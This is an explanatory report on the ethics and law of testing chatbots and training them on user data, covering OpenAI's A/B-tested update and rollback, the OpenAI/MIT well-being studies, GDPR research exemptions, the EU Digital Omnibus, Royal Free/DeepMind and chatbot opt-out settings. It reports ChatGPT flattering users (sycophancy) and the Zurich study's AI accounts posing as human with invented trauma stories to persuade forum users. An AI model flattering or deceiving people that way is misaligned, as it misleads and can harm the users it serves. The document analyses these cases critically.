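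OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its other checks before release tested for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. Its safety evaluations focused on harm from malicious users, though some tests covered subjects such as suicide and health. The company later said it had been wrong to trust users' positive reactions over its staff's doubts.

Meyer defends A/B tests because they can reveal problems before a company imposes a change on everyone. Whether a test protects users in this way depends heavily on what the company chooses to measure. OpenAI's test did not measure the relevant harm, so it could not reveal it. The test exposed a small group to the new model and then gave the company a reason to expose everyone else.

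OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. After two days of monitoring, it altered the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add an opt-in early testing phase in some cases. None of these changes involves an outside ethics committee.

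A company can look for flattery by its chatbot without changing what users see. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. According to an excerpt quoted by Willison, 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships contained sycophantic behaviour. A company could use figures like these to decide where a new version needs closer testing, although they do not show whether the flattery harmed anyone.

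### Logs and volunteers

Months before the April update, OpenAI had studied some of the emotional effects its release checks did not cover. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* covers both the trial OpenAI ran with MIT and a much larger study of ordinary users. In the larger study, OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, requests for emotional support and the chatbot's use of pet names.

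OpenAI compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with heavy users. Each day it identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added them to the heavy group, and followed them for the rest of the study. It also offered both groups a pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses. Most heavy users rarely or never showed most of the signs, but a small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

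The paper mentions IRB approval only for the trial. For the log study, it describes privacy measures instead: no human read the conversations, and OpenAI stored only the categories that the classifiers produced. But OpenAI linked those categories to internal user identifiers so that it could follow people over time and match them to their survey answers. If the Common Rule had applied, the log study would probably have counted as research with human subjects, because it was meant to show how people in general use chatbots emotionally and it used information about particular users whose accounts OpenAI held.

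OpenAI's staff analysed the logs, while MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions and worked closely with OpenAI on the trial. This division of work resembles that in Facebook's experiment, where Cornell had a limited role. An important difference is that OpenAI observed these users without changing their chatbot for the study.

Participants in the trial had more protection. Besides obtaining IRB review and consent, Fang and colleagues report that they listed sources of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey. They also report monitoring use daily for extreme cases and finding none. OpenAI removed identifying details from conversations before passing them to MIT.

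Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the consented study completed it. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so lonelier people may have talked more. They did randomly assign the type of voice and the kind of conversation, so conclusions about the effects of those are firmer. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, close to the required minimum, and most had never used the voice mode before. The log study included the heavy users whom the consented study largely missed, but it could not show whether ChatGPT had affected them.

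### OpenAI's rule on consent

OpenAI's researchers write that they needed volunteers because they believe users of a platform should know about, and opt in to, any experiment relating to emotional well-being, especially one that looks for psychological harm. This is stricter than the Common Rule, under which an IRB can sometimes waive consent. But the paper presents it as a belief rather than a company rule, and doesn't give a procedure for applying it or name anyone to decide which experiments it covers.

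Whether OpenAI's principle requires consent also depends on what an experiment is about. OpenAI published the principle only weeks before it released the April update. The A/B test of that update changed how a chatbot responded to people's emotions, but it measured approval and use, so the company could say that it was not an experiment on well-being. If OpenAI had also measured distress, its principle would have required it to ask users first. A company that follows such a rule literally can avoid asking for consent by not checking for harm.

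Under a better version, the company would ask users to opt in whenever staff had reason to think a new personality could affect people's emotional state, even if it didn't plan to measure the effect. Someone would still have to make that judgement, and OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle. But its testers noticed the change in tone before release, so they could have raised the question.

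### Why the Zurich study met more scrutiny

The Zurich team posted 1,783 comments in one forum. It received a formal warning, faced legal demands, and its paper went unpublished. OpenAI changed the conversational style of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and the main consequences were public criticism and an embarrassing reversal. Oddly, the smaller project had to go before an ethics committee, while the larger one apparently did not.

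Research can attract complaints even when researchers don't intervene with participants. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how a team led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after extensive complaints, although the team had reported ethical approval. Companies continually analyse users' words, but they usually don't publish a paper that those users can find and object to.

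The research label explains only part of the difference. The Zurich study passed its accounts off as human, invented traumatic experiences for them and broke the forum's rules. ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to an AI, even if they did not know that its personality had changed. The OpenAI and MIT trial was as clearly research as the Zurich study, but its participants had agreed to take part.

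There is also a good argument that academics owe people more than companies do. Academics ask for public money, trust and access to people's lives on the basis that they are pursuing knowledge. People on r/ChangeMyView had no dealings with the University of Zurich and received no service from it, whereas ChatGPT users have chosen the product and may benefit when it improves. Academics who abuse trust also make it harder for other researchers to recruit participants.

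This argument supports strict review of academic work, but it doesn't justify exempting companies from review. If a chatbot encourages someone to act impulsively, the harm to that person is the same whether the organisation behind it wanted knowledge or profit. Profit is, if anything, a weaker reason than knowledge for exposing people to risk without their consent.

Stricter rules for academics alone could also leave the public knowing less about chatbots. Companies would continue to learn from their own users, while outside researchers would find it harder to check those companies. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but as the title suggests, they do not want such research to end.

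### Asking the example company's users

Under OpenAI's stated principle, the example company would have to ask users before comparing its two chatbots, because it plans to look for signs of distress. It could not simply copy the MIT trial, because questionnaires in a group of 981 people can detect a general rise in loneliness but not a rare harm. At the rates OpenAI has reported, a group that size would be expected to include fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and one or two with potentially heightened attachment.

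Paying 200,000 volunteers $100 each would cost $20 million, while inviting users through a message in the app would cost little. Those who accepted might differ from those who refused, and people in distress might be less likely to respond, so the results might not hold for everyone. But the company could still assign the volunteers randomly and compare the two groups fairly. The invitation could explain that the company is testing two personalities, one warmer than the other, and that anyone may return to the old version at any time. It would not need to say which personality each person would get.

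## "Scientific research" in European data-protection law

Under the Common Rule, calling an activity research can bring a company extra duties, so the company has a reason to call it something else. In the EU, the company has a reason to call the activity research, because the GDPR already applies to almost everything a chatbot company does with its users' conversations and relaxes several of its rules for scientific research. The example company's lawyers might therefore describe the same two-week comparison as product improvement in the US and as scientific research in the EU.

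### What the GDPR allows researchers to do

Several articles of the GDPR make concessions to scientific research:

| Article | Ordinary rule | Concession for scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b) | An organisation may reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one | The law presumes that research is compatible |
| 5(1)(e) | It must not keep identifiable data longer than the purpose requires | It may keep data longer if it will use them solely for research or a few similar purposes |
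| 9(2)(j) | It may not use sensitive data, such as health data, without a special justification | EU or national law may permit the use for research |
| 14(5)(b) | It must inform people when it gets their data from someone else | It need not do so if this is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research |
| 17(3)(d) | It must often erase data on request | It may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
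| 21(6) | It must often stop using data when someone objects | It may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest |

Presumed compatibility is probably the most valuable of these to an AI developer. If someone asks a chatbot about a divorce, a company that wants to reuse the message for a different purpose without fresh consent must ordinarily consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the message is and how the reuse might affect the writer. It can skip this test if the new purpose is research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) add that the test is also unnecessary when one organisation gives data to another for research. The example company could give chats to a university on this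 basis.

The presumption doesn't apply in reverse. If the company collects data for a study and later wants to use them to train a product, it has to carry out the compatibility test.

To be lawful, a compatible use also needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds, and the company's original ground may not cover the research. According to the EDPB, an organisation can often keep relying on legitimate interest, but consent to one use may not extend to another. Legitimate interest requires the organisation to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and genuine research counts heavily in that balance. The research label can therefore help a company both justify the change of purpose and establish a legal ground.

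If the company prefers to rely on consent, it can ask users to agree to an area of research, such as the emotional effects of chatbots, when it cannot yet describe each study. This is called broad consent, and it requires extra safeguards. The company can't make such consent a condition of using the chatbot unless the research is necessary for the service and closely connected to it. Facebook's argument that users had agreed to research by opening an account would probably fail for this reason.

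Looking for signs of psychosis or mania is harder to justify than counting return visits, because those signs are likely to be health data. The presumption of compatibility covers sensitive data, but the company also needs a specific exception to the ban on using such data. For research, the exception is usually a law that permits the study or the explicit consent of the people in it.

Research data may be stored for longer, but a company cannot keep every conversation indefinitely just because it might be useful to science one day. The EDPB would require the company to name at least an area of research, show that future studies are reasonably foreseeable, keep only the categories of data those studies need, and regularly review whether it still needs the data.

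The exemption from notice would not help the example company much at present. It is in Article 14, which covers data that an organisation gets from a source other than the person the data is about, such as a public website. The company gets chats directly from its users, so Article 13 applies. Article 13 has no research exemption, so the company must tell users about a new purpose before using their chats for it. This may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a negotiating note from June, lists an exemption from notice for research that reuses data.

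In return for these concessions, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data if they can do the study with it, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. They may use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, they may also need independent ethical oversight, a secure computing environment or limits on what they publish.

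### A broad recital and a narrower reading

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. The closest thing to a definition is Recital 159, part of the law's introduction, which guides interpretation but creates no rights or duties. Under this recital, the term should be interpreted broadly to include "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. Training a commercial chatbot is privately funded technological development, so a company could read the recital as covering its whole business.

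The EDPB rejects that reading. It accepts that the concept of scientific research is broad but holds that it "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning", and that only genuinely scientific work benefits. On this view, the recital means that some technological development can be scientific research, even when a company does it for profit, but not all of it qualifies.

To separate genuine research from the rest, the draft guidelines give six factors:

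1. The researchers work methodically, testing a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, pursuing a stated objective.
2. They follow the ethical standards of their field, including those on consent to take part and on oversight.
3. They aim for verifiable results, open their methods, data and conclusions to criticism, and share the results, subject to limits such as trade secrets.
4. They are qualified, or work under someone who is, and can choose their questions and methods and publish without undue pressure.
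5. They aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though they may also have commercial aims.
6. Their work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

An activity that meets all six factors can be presumed to be scientific research. If it misses any, the organisation has to justify the label and be able to prove its case, which is easier the more factors the activity meets. The EDPB adopted this version on 15 April 2026 for public consultation, so the final wording may differ.

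The Common Rule's definition depends mainly on what a project is designed to find out. The EDPB considers this in its fifth and sixth factors, but it also considers who does the work, how they treat people and whether others can check the results. Publication is therefore relevant in Europe, although US regulators do not treat it as a test of research.

In the United States, federally funded research on people may need ethics review because it is research, whereas the EDPB's draft treats the lack of any ethical oversight as evidence that a project is not research. If the Common Rule had applied to Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotion, the missing consent and outside review would have been failings in a research project. Under the EDPB's factors, they would have weakened Facebook's claim to the concessions for research.

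### The start-up and the retailer

The EDPB illustrates the factors with invented companies. One, GSPM AI, is a start-up that wants to study bias in generative AI models. It applies for funding from a foundation that supports only projects with established scientific methods, ethical review and public results. The start-up forms a joint team with a university faculty that works on robotics and AI, and the university's ethics board reviews the plan. The team later publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that the project is scientific research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially.

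The other company is a retailer that analyses online sales to learn what different groups of customers buy, how often they visit and how many come back. Its marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results, and the only aim is to sell more. The EDPB finds that the analysis meets none of the factors.

These cases are easy because the start-up has a grant, a university partner, an ethics board and a published paper, and the retailer has none of these. Most research inside AI companies has only some of them.

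The table applies the factors to three activities: a bias study like GSPM AI's, the example company's two-week A/B test, and the training of an ordinary commercial chatbot.

| Factor | Published bias study | The example company's A/B test | Training a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Met | Met: random assignment, measures chosen in advance | Partly met: systematic engineering, often without a hypothesis |
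| Ethics | Met | Not met: no consent to take part, no ethical oversight | Doubtful: people whose data the company uses have rarely agreed to join a study |
| Verifiability and sharing | Met | Not met: the company keeps the results | Usually not met: companies keep much of the data and method secret |
| Independence | Met | Not met: the team works for the managers who will decide on the launch | Doubtful: qualified staff, but the company sets the goal |
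| Aim | Met | Doubtful: mainly to choose a version, partly to detect harm | Doubtful: mainly to build a product |
| Potential contribution | Met | Met: it could show whether a warm chatbot distresses people | Sometimes met: a new training technique may qualify |

The A/B test clearly meets two of the six. Counting how many users return is almost exactly what the retailer does, so this half of the comparison has little chance of qualifying. The search for signs of distress is closer to science, but the company would still have to explain why a secret study without ethical review deserves the concessions.

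The company could strengthen its claim by writing down its hypotheses, submitting the test plan to an ethics board, asking users to take part and promising the team that it may publish whatever it finds. OpenAI and MIT did most of this in their 28-day trial. These steps would also protect users, which is an advantage of judging research by how people carry it out as well as by its purpose.

A determined company could still satisfy the factors on paper. It could choose a friendly ethics board, employ people with doctorates and promise to share results later, since the draft accepts future sharing and allows for trade secrets. The company also makes the first judgement itself and may have to defend it only if an authority asks.

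The factors may also exclude some good work. An experienced hobbyist who finds a flaw in a chatbot may have no access to an ethics board, and a company scientist may do careful work that the employer won't let anyone publish. Under the draft, an activity that misses a factor can still qualify as scientific research, but people without lawyers will find it hardest to make that argument.

### When training a model is research

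Training can be research, even though commercial training scores poorly. Suppose a team trains two versions of a model, one partly on users' thumbs-up clicks and one without them, to find out whether training on the clicks makes a model flatter users. The training is then a step in an experiment. If the team also follows an ethical plan and publishes its findings, there is a good case for calling the training research, even if the computations are the same as those for a product.

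Developing a tool can also qualify as scientific research. In another of the EDPB's examples, a private institute collects social media posts to study how people write a dialect. It then reuses the posts to develop a spelling app for the dialect's speakers, to study how their writing improves over time. The EDPB presumes that this second use is compatible with the first, because the app serves another research project. If the institute wanted to use the posts to build an app for sale, it could not rely on the presumption.

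Preparing data may also count as scientific research. The draft mentions sorting, labelling and filtering, as long as these have a clear scientific objective. Labelling chats would qualify if done for GSPM AI's bias study but not if done for an ordinary product.

Problems arise when a model from an experiment turns out to be good enough to sell. An organisation can have other purposes alongside research from the start, but the concessions for research cover only the research. If the organisation kept old chats under the rule on longer storage, it kept them solely for research (or a few similar purposes) and cannot rely on that rule to use them to improve the product. To check whether the research was genuine, an authority could look at what happened to the model afterwards.

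### The proposed definition

The Commission's omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, in a new Article 4(38). According to Stephen Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. Wyber writes as an advocate for Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers, universities and libraries.

The definition begins with "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. The research may also serve a commercial interest.

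These conditions match three of the EDPB's six factors: ethics, aim and potential contribution. The Commission left out systematic method, verifiable and shared results, and the independence of the researchers. The last two are the hardest for commercial AI training to meet. A company could say that its new chatbot applies existing knowledge in a new way and will benefit society, and that its engineers follow the ethical standards of the AI industry. The argument might fail, but it would be much stronger than under the EDPB's draft.

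The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has changed its approach more than once. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the definition in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council brought the definition back in a different form. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that several governments had asked for a common definition, and that the new one drew on the EDPB's guidelines, adopted two days before. The new definition again included independence, systematic method, transparency and verifiable results. The country chairing the talks argued that this would give organisations legal certainty while setting clear limits.

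The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) is a later draft, dated 22 June. Its recitals describe support for innovation as something research can do, rather than as the starting point. They would also have an organisation justify the research label case by case from the activity's "objective characteristics", not just its name. The governments were not ready to approve a text that month. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the item came off a meeting's agenda and passed to Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July.

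The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not research. The position is not law. Talks between the institutions can begin only after the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. For now, companies have to work with the existing GDPR and Recital 159.

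The October text also includes a separate article on legitimate interest as a ground for AI development, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Developers would then have less need to describe training as research to establish a legal ground, but the article would not give them the concessions on storage or compatibility.

### Should building and testing AI count?

The Commission's definition does not mention AI. In the European Parliament, some members want to add that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can count as scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. Wyber reports that others, from parties on the far left and far right, want to exclude developing, training or optimising AI.

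Supporters of including AI in the definition can cite the EU's own policy, since the Commission is trying to attract AI researchers to Europe and has launched a virtual institute for AI in science. Wyber sees a tension between that effort and a definition that could exclude much of what those researchers do. A university that trains a model to test a theory of language is doing science by any ordinary standard, but an exclusion for AI training might deny it the concessions that a linguist using traditional methods would receive.

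The argument for excluding AI training from "scientific research" is that research status weakens people's control over their data, and AI companies store more conversations than almost anyone else. If training counts as research, a company may be able to reuse chats without a compatibility test and resist some erasure requests. People accept such limits for medical studies partly because everyone may benefit from the findings. They have less reason to accept them for a product whose makers keep the findings to themselves.

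Both amendments have weaknesses. A blanket exclusion would make the result depend on words such as "optimisation", and it could exclude GSPM AI's study if the team retrained a model to see whether its bias decreased. The inclusive amendment adds little legally, because AI work that meets the general conditions would qualify without it. In practice, though, companies could quote the sentence and ignore the conditions. Strong conditions on independence and openness would address the concern about commercial training without singling out AI.

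The two members in charge of the file disagree about commercial work more generally. Their joint draft of June 2026 largely kept the Commission's definition, but each has since proposed a different one. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's definition of research and development, which economists use to measure spending on innovation. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would remove the sentence on commercial interests and limit the definition to autonomous work in the public interest. Axel Voss, a German member, argues that work should qualify as research based on its purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, regardless of whether it takes place in a university, a public body or a company.

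Kaljurand's version would protect users better against companies that present product work as science. It might also exclude useful company research, such as a study of whether a chatbot worsens users' mental health, if the company could not show enough independence. Salla's version would probably cover such a study, but also more ordinary development. Some members would delete the definition because they fear it will become a basis for lighter duties. Wyber replies that regulators and courts would then have to draw the line case by case, as they do now.

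Science Europe, an association of research organisations, objects to the emphasis on innovation. Its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, argues that an activity should count as research because of its nature and methods, not its expected practical use. Science Europe welcomes the progress in the Council's October text but wants the definition to recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research.

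Reproducibility research repeats earlier work to see whether the result holds. It may produce no innovation and, if the first team was right, no new finding. Yet someone who repeats an AI company's study of its own chatbot may be the only outside check on the company's claims. A definition of scientific research based on usefulness could favour the company that builds the chatbot over the scientist who checks it. A definition based on method alone would be too broad, because it could include large A/B tests, which are often methodologically excellent. Science Europe avoids this by also asking for ethical standards, transparency, openness and independence.

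Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* expects the omnibus proposal's definition of scientific research to guide courts and future legislation. It also mentions the debate over whether LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI, does scientific research. Copyright law gives researchers special permission to copy material for data mining, so that debate affects authors and photographers as well as people's privacy. EARE (2026), an alliance that lobbies on research policy, points out that the omnibus defines scientific research one way for the GDPR and another for the Data Act.

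### The UK's definition

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament has already added a definition of scientific research to it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines it as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", regardless of who funds it or whether it has a commercial aim. Technological development counts only to the extent that it can reasonably be described as scientific, a limit that Recital 159 of the EU GDPR does not state.

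During the debates, Viscount Colville of Culross and other members of the House of Lords warned that this wording could let AI companies train commercial models on people's data by calling it scientific research. The Lords added a condition that the research must be in the public interest. The government opposed the condition, partly because scientists doing basic research often can't show in advance who will benefit, and the House of Commons removed it. A separate, longer and better-known dispute over the same bill concerned whether AI developers should disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

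Both sides made valid arguments. A public-interest condition would burden a mathematician more than an AI company with a large legal department, which could easily describe a better chatbot as good for the public. Without the condition, though, the Act relies on the word "reasonably" to decide what the EDPB assesses with six factors, and it doesn't say how much secrecy or commercial control is compatible with science.

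The example company would therefore have a stronger argument under UK law than under the EDPB's draft. A randomised comparison of how two chatbots affect 200,000 people seems scientific, even if nobody outside the company reads the results. But the UK's research provisions exclude any use of data likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. The company would have to argue that the warmer chatbot is unlikely to cause either, or that any distress would come from the chatbot rather than from the use of people's data.

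## Training, testing and "improving the service" as uses of personal data

A company that cannot call its work scientific research has to justify each use of people's data under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Article 5 requires the purposes for which data is collected to be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and limits reuse to compatible purposes. Purpose matters because the same record can help or harm someone depending on how others use it. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to use the information for treatment and would object if an insurer used it to set a premium.

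A purpose also has to be specific enough for people to tell what it includes. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that the EDPB later replaced, gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. "Improving the service" is vague in the same way. It could mean fixing a crash, counting return visits, paying contractors to read conversations or training a new model on them. Many people would accept the use of their data to fix a crash but not to train a model.

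### Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three public hospitals, agreed to share patient records with Google, the owner of the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to help clinicians identify and treat acute kidney injury. According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024), the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people that October and continued to send new data until September 2017. The records covered people who had attended its hospitals or whose blood tests its laboratories had processed, and some included clinicians' notes. The trust did not tell these patients or ask for their consent.

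DeepMind designed the Streams app with made-up data. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, DeepMind then began using real records on 18 November 2015 to test whether the app was safe and effective. Clinicians began using Streams on patients only in February 2017.

The trust justified its use of the data as "direct care". In English law, clinicians can rely on a patient's implied consent when they share confidential information to treat that patient. Someone who agrees to a blood test, for example, implicitly agrees to let a laboratory see the result. The Royal Free argued that Streams needed careful safety testing before anyone relied on it, and that DeepMind could use the data only on the trust's instructions.

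Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidential information, agreed that testing was important. But in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she told the trust that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent depends on what patients can reasonably expect. Someone who went to the Royal Free with a broken wrist received no care from the test of a kidney app and had no reason to expect their data to be used in it.

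The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, reached a similar conclusion in July 2017. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announced that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law in force before the GDPR, partly because it had not adequately informed patients about the test. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit.

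The finding was against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. The law firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement largely a "red herring", because most of the criticisms would have applied equally if the trust had built and tested the app itself. Hospital staff may read a record to treat a patient, but they need a different justification to test software on it.

The contract entitled Google and DeepMind to use the data for purposes beyond direct care. In November 2015 an NHS research ethics committee also approved a separate DeepMind project that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration, but the company did not pursue it. The scale of the testing is disputed. Google said it involved the data of 200 to 300 patients, while the claimants, citing a letter from the ICO, said 1.6 million. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide which figure was correct.

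The trust's audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded in 2018 that the testing could count as direct care after all. Linklaters judged the question by the clinician's conscience. Caldicott replied, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, that it should be judged by the patient's reasonable expectations. The ICO, in *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), also found the audit's approach inconsistent with accepted thinking, although confidentiality law was outside its remit. The ICO nevertheless closed the case and accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. It had objected to the justification and the lack of notice, not to all testing on real records.

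Patients have had less success in court. Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had transferred. Every member of the group in this kind of action needs a viable claim, so the judges considered the weakest possible one. They imagined a patient whose record held only trivial details of a brief visit, which the patient had already made public. That claim would fail, so the High Court struck out the whole action in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. Both sides accepted that individual patients might still sue and win, subject to time limits. Few are likely to try, because one person's damages would probably be small compared with the cost of suing. 5 Essex Chambers expects the ruling to end such group claims over personal information (*End of the road for representative information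 law claims*, 2025).

### Foresight

Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a person's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records contained more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from November 2018 to December 2023. The data and the model stayed inside a secure NHS computing environment.

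The dispute was over data that the health service had collected from general practitioners (GPs) for Covid-19 research. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, paused the project. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that anyone was using the data to train an AI model. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that the data was not "being used beyond its scope". The committee called on NHS England to refer itself to the ICO.

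NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", which could cover almost any illness since 2020. The case study also lists expansion beyond Covid-related research among the team's next steps, which implies that the existing work was within the limit. That is difficult to assess for a model trained on whole medical histories. Unlike an ordinary Covid study, which answers a specific question, such a model also learns about heart disease and cancer, whatever its developers intend to use it for.

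An NHS England spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz also said that the training data were anonymised, so the GDPR would not apply. The purpose of the training would then be irrelevant to data-protection law. But de-identified data are not necessarily anonymous. A record without a name may still show the dates of three births and a broken leg, which could be enough for an acquaintance to recognise the patient. The campaign group medConfidential, a fierce critic of the project, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the records remain personal data, and reports that the ICO agrees. In its complaint to the ICO, medConfidential (2025) also said that the only entry in a public register of data uses was one line from 2020, three years before the project began.

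Foresight is apparently still paused. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the researchers published a preprint in August 2026, but says that no results had passed the checks needed to leave the secure environment before the pause. It also reports that a government direction in 2026 permitted wider reuse of the Covid GP data. In November 2025, MediFormatica listed the plan for that direction under the title "GP Data for Consented Research". From its title, the direction seems to concern people who have agreed to take part in studies, so it would not obviously authorise a model trained on data from almost everyone in England. The ICO has not published a ruling on whether training Foresight counted as Covid-19 research.

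### What "help improve" covers in a chatbot

Chatbot companies usually ask for permission in broader terms than the health service did. Christakis compared the policies and settings of five services in February 2026 and found that companies routinely use a label such as "help improve" to cover training future models, adjusting existing ones, building safety filters, and general analysis and debugging. A single switch may control only some of these uses.

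| Service | Trains on chats by default | How to refuse | Limits of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click permits training on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Generally, while "Keep Activity" is on | Switch off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Feedback may still go into training, and the service stops saving new chats to the user's history |
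| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Switch off "Help Improve Claude", or use an incognito chat | Chats flagged by safety filters may still go into safety models and safety research |
| Grok | Yes | Change the privacy settings, or use a private chat | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click permits training on the conversation |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, though the policy permits it | The policy mentions an opt-out but gives no clear route | Unclear |

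Someone who clicks thumbs-down on ChatGPT probably means to report one bad answer, but the click allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user had switched training off. Companies can reasonably argue that a rating is hard to interpret without the messages before it, but that is a reason to ask for the user's consent at the time of the click rather than treat the click as consent.

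A setting can also control more than its name suggests. If Claude users leave "Help Improve Claude" on, Anthropic may keep their data in its back-end systems for up to five years instead of 30 days, unless they delete the conversation. On Gemini, turning off "Keep Activity" makes it hard to return to an earlier conversation, so a user may leave it on to keep a chat history without having any opinion about training.

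Safety review is easier to justify as an exception, because abusers could otherwise opt out of detection. But a company can detect abuse in a conversation without later training a safety filter on it, and an innocent user may not know that a filter flagged their chat. People who write about distressing subjects are probably flagged more often. A human-reviewed chat can sometimes remain in storage for up to three years after the user deletes it.

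Even a complete refusal applies mainly to the future, because companies cannot reliably remove a conversation's influence from a model they have already trained. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis recommends separate controls for product analytics, safety operations and training, and an opt-out that a feedback click cannot override. Separate controls would also help companies comply with Article 5 by making them specify each use.

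### Legitimate interest as an alternative to consent

A default setting that permits training is not consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. The main alternative is legitimate interest. In *Opinion 28/2024*, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data-protection authority, the board accepted that AI developers can sometimes rely on this ground. They have to pass three tests:

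1. The interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
2. The use of personal data must be necessary, so the developer has to consider whether less data, or none, would achieve the same aim.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

The third test depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. The board listed factors such as their relationship with the company, the nature of the service and where the data came from. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people expected their data to be used for training. Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favour, for example removing names or giving people time to object before training starts. Article 21 also gives people a right to object afterwards, but the company can refuse if it has compelling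 grounds.

Under the opinion, a trained model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A developer cannot assume that a model meets this test because it stores numbers instead of sentences. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, its later use may also be unlawful, and authorities can order remedies that include erasing the model. The GDPR does not apply to the later operation of an anonymous model.

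Regulators and courts have to apply these tests case by case, which leaves developers unsure what they may do. In May 2025, for example, a consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused an interim order and provisionally accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Training on private chatbot conversations would be harder to defend, since users did not write them for the public.

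### The AI clause in the Council's text

Article 88bis of the Digital Omnibus, in the version that EU governments agreed in October 2026, covers these uses of personal data but is not yet law. In *AI* (2026), noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the clause "digital expropriation". noyb says it would let companies generally assume that their interests prevail whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI". That would include chats and social media posts from decades ago, and data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. noyb dismisses the clause's references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to comply, because both already apply.

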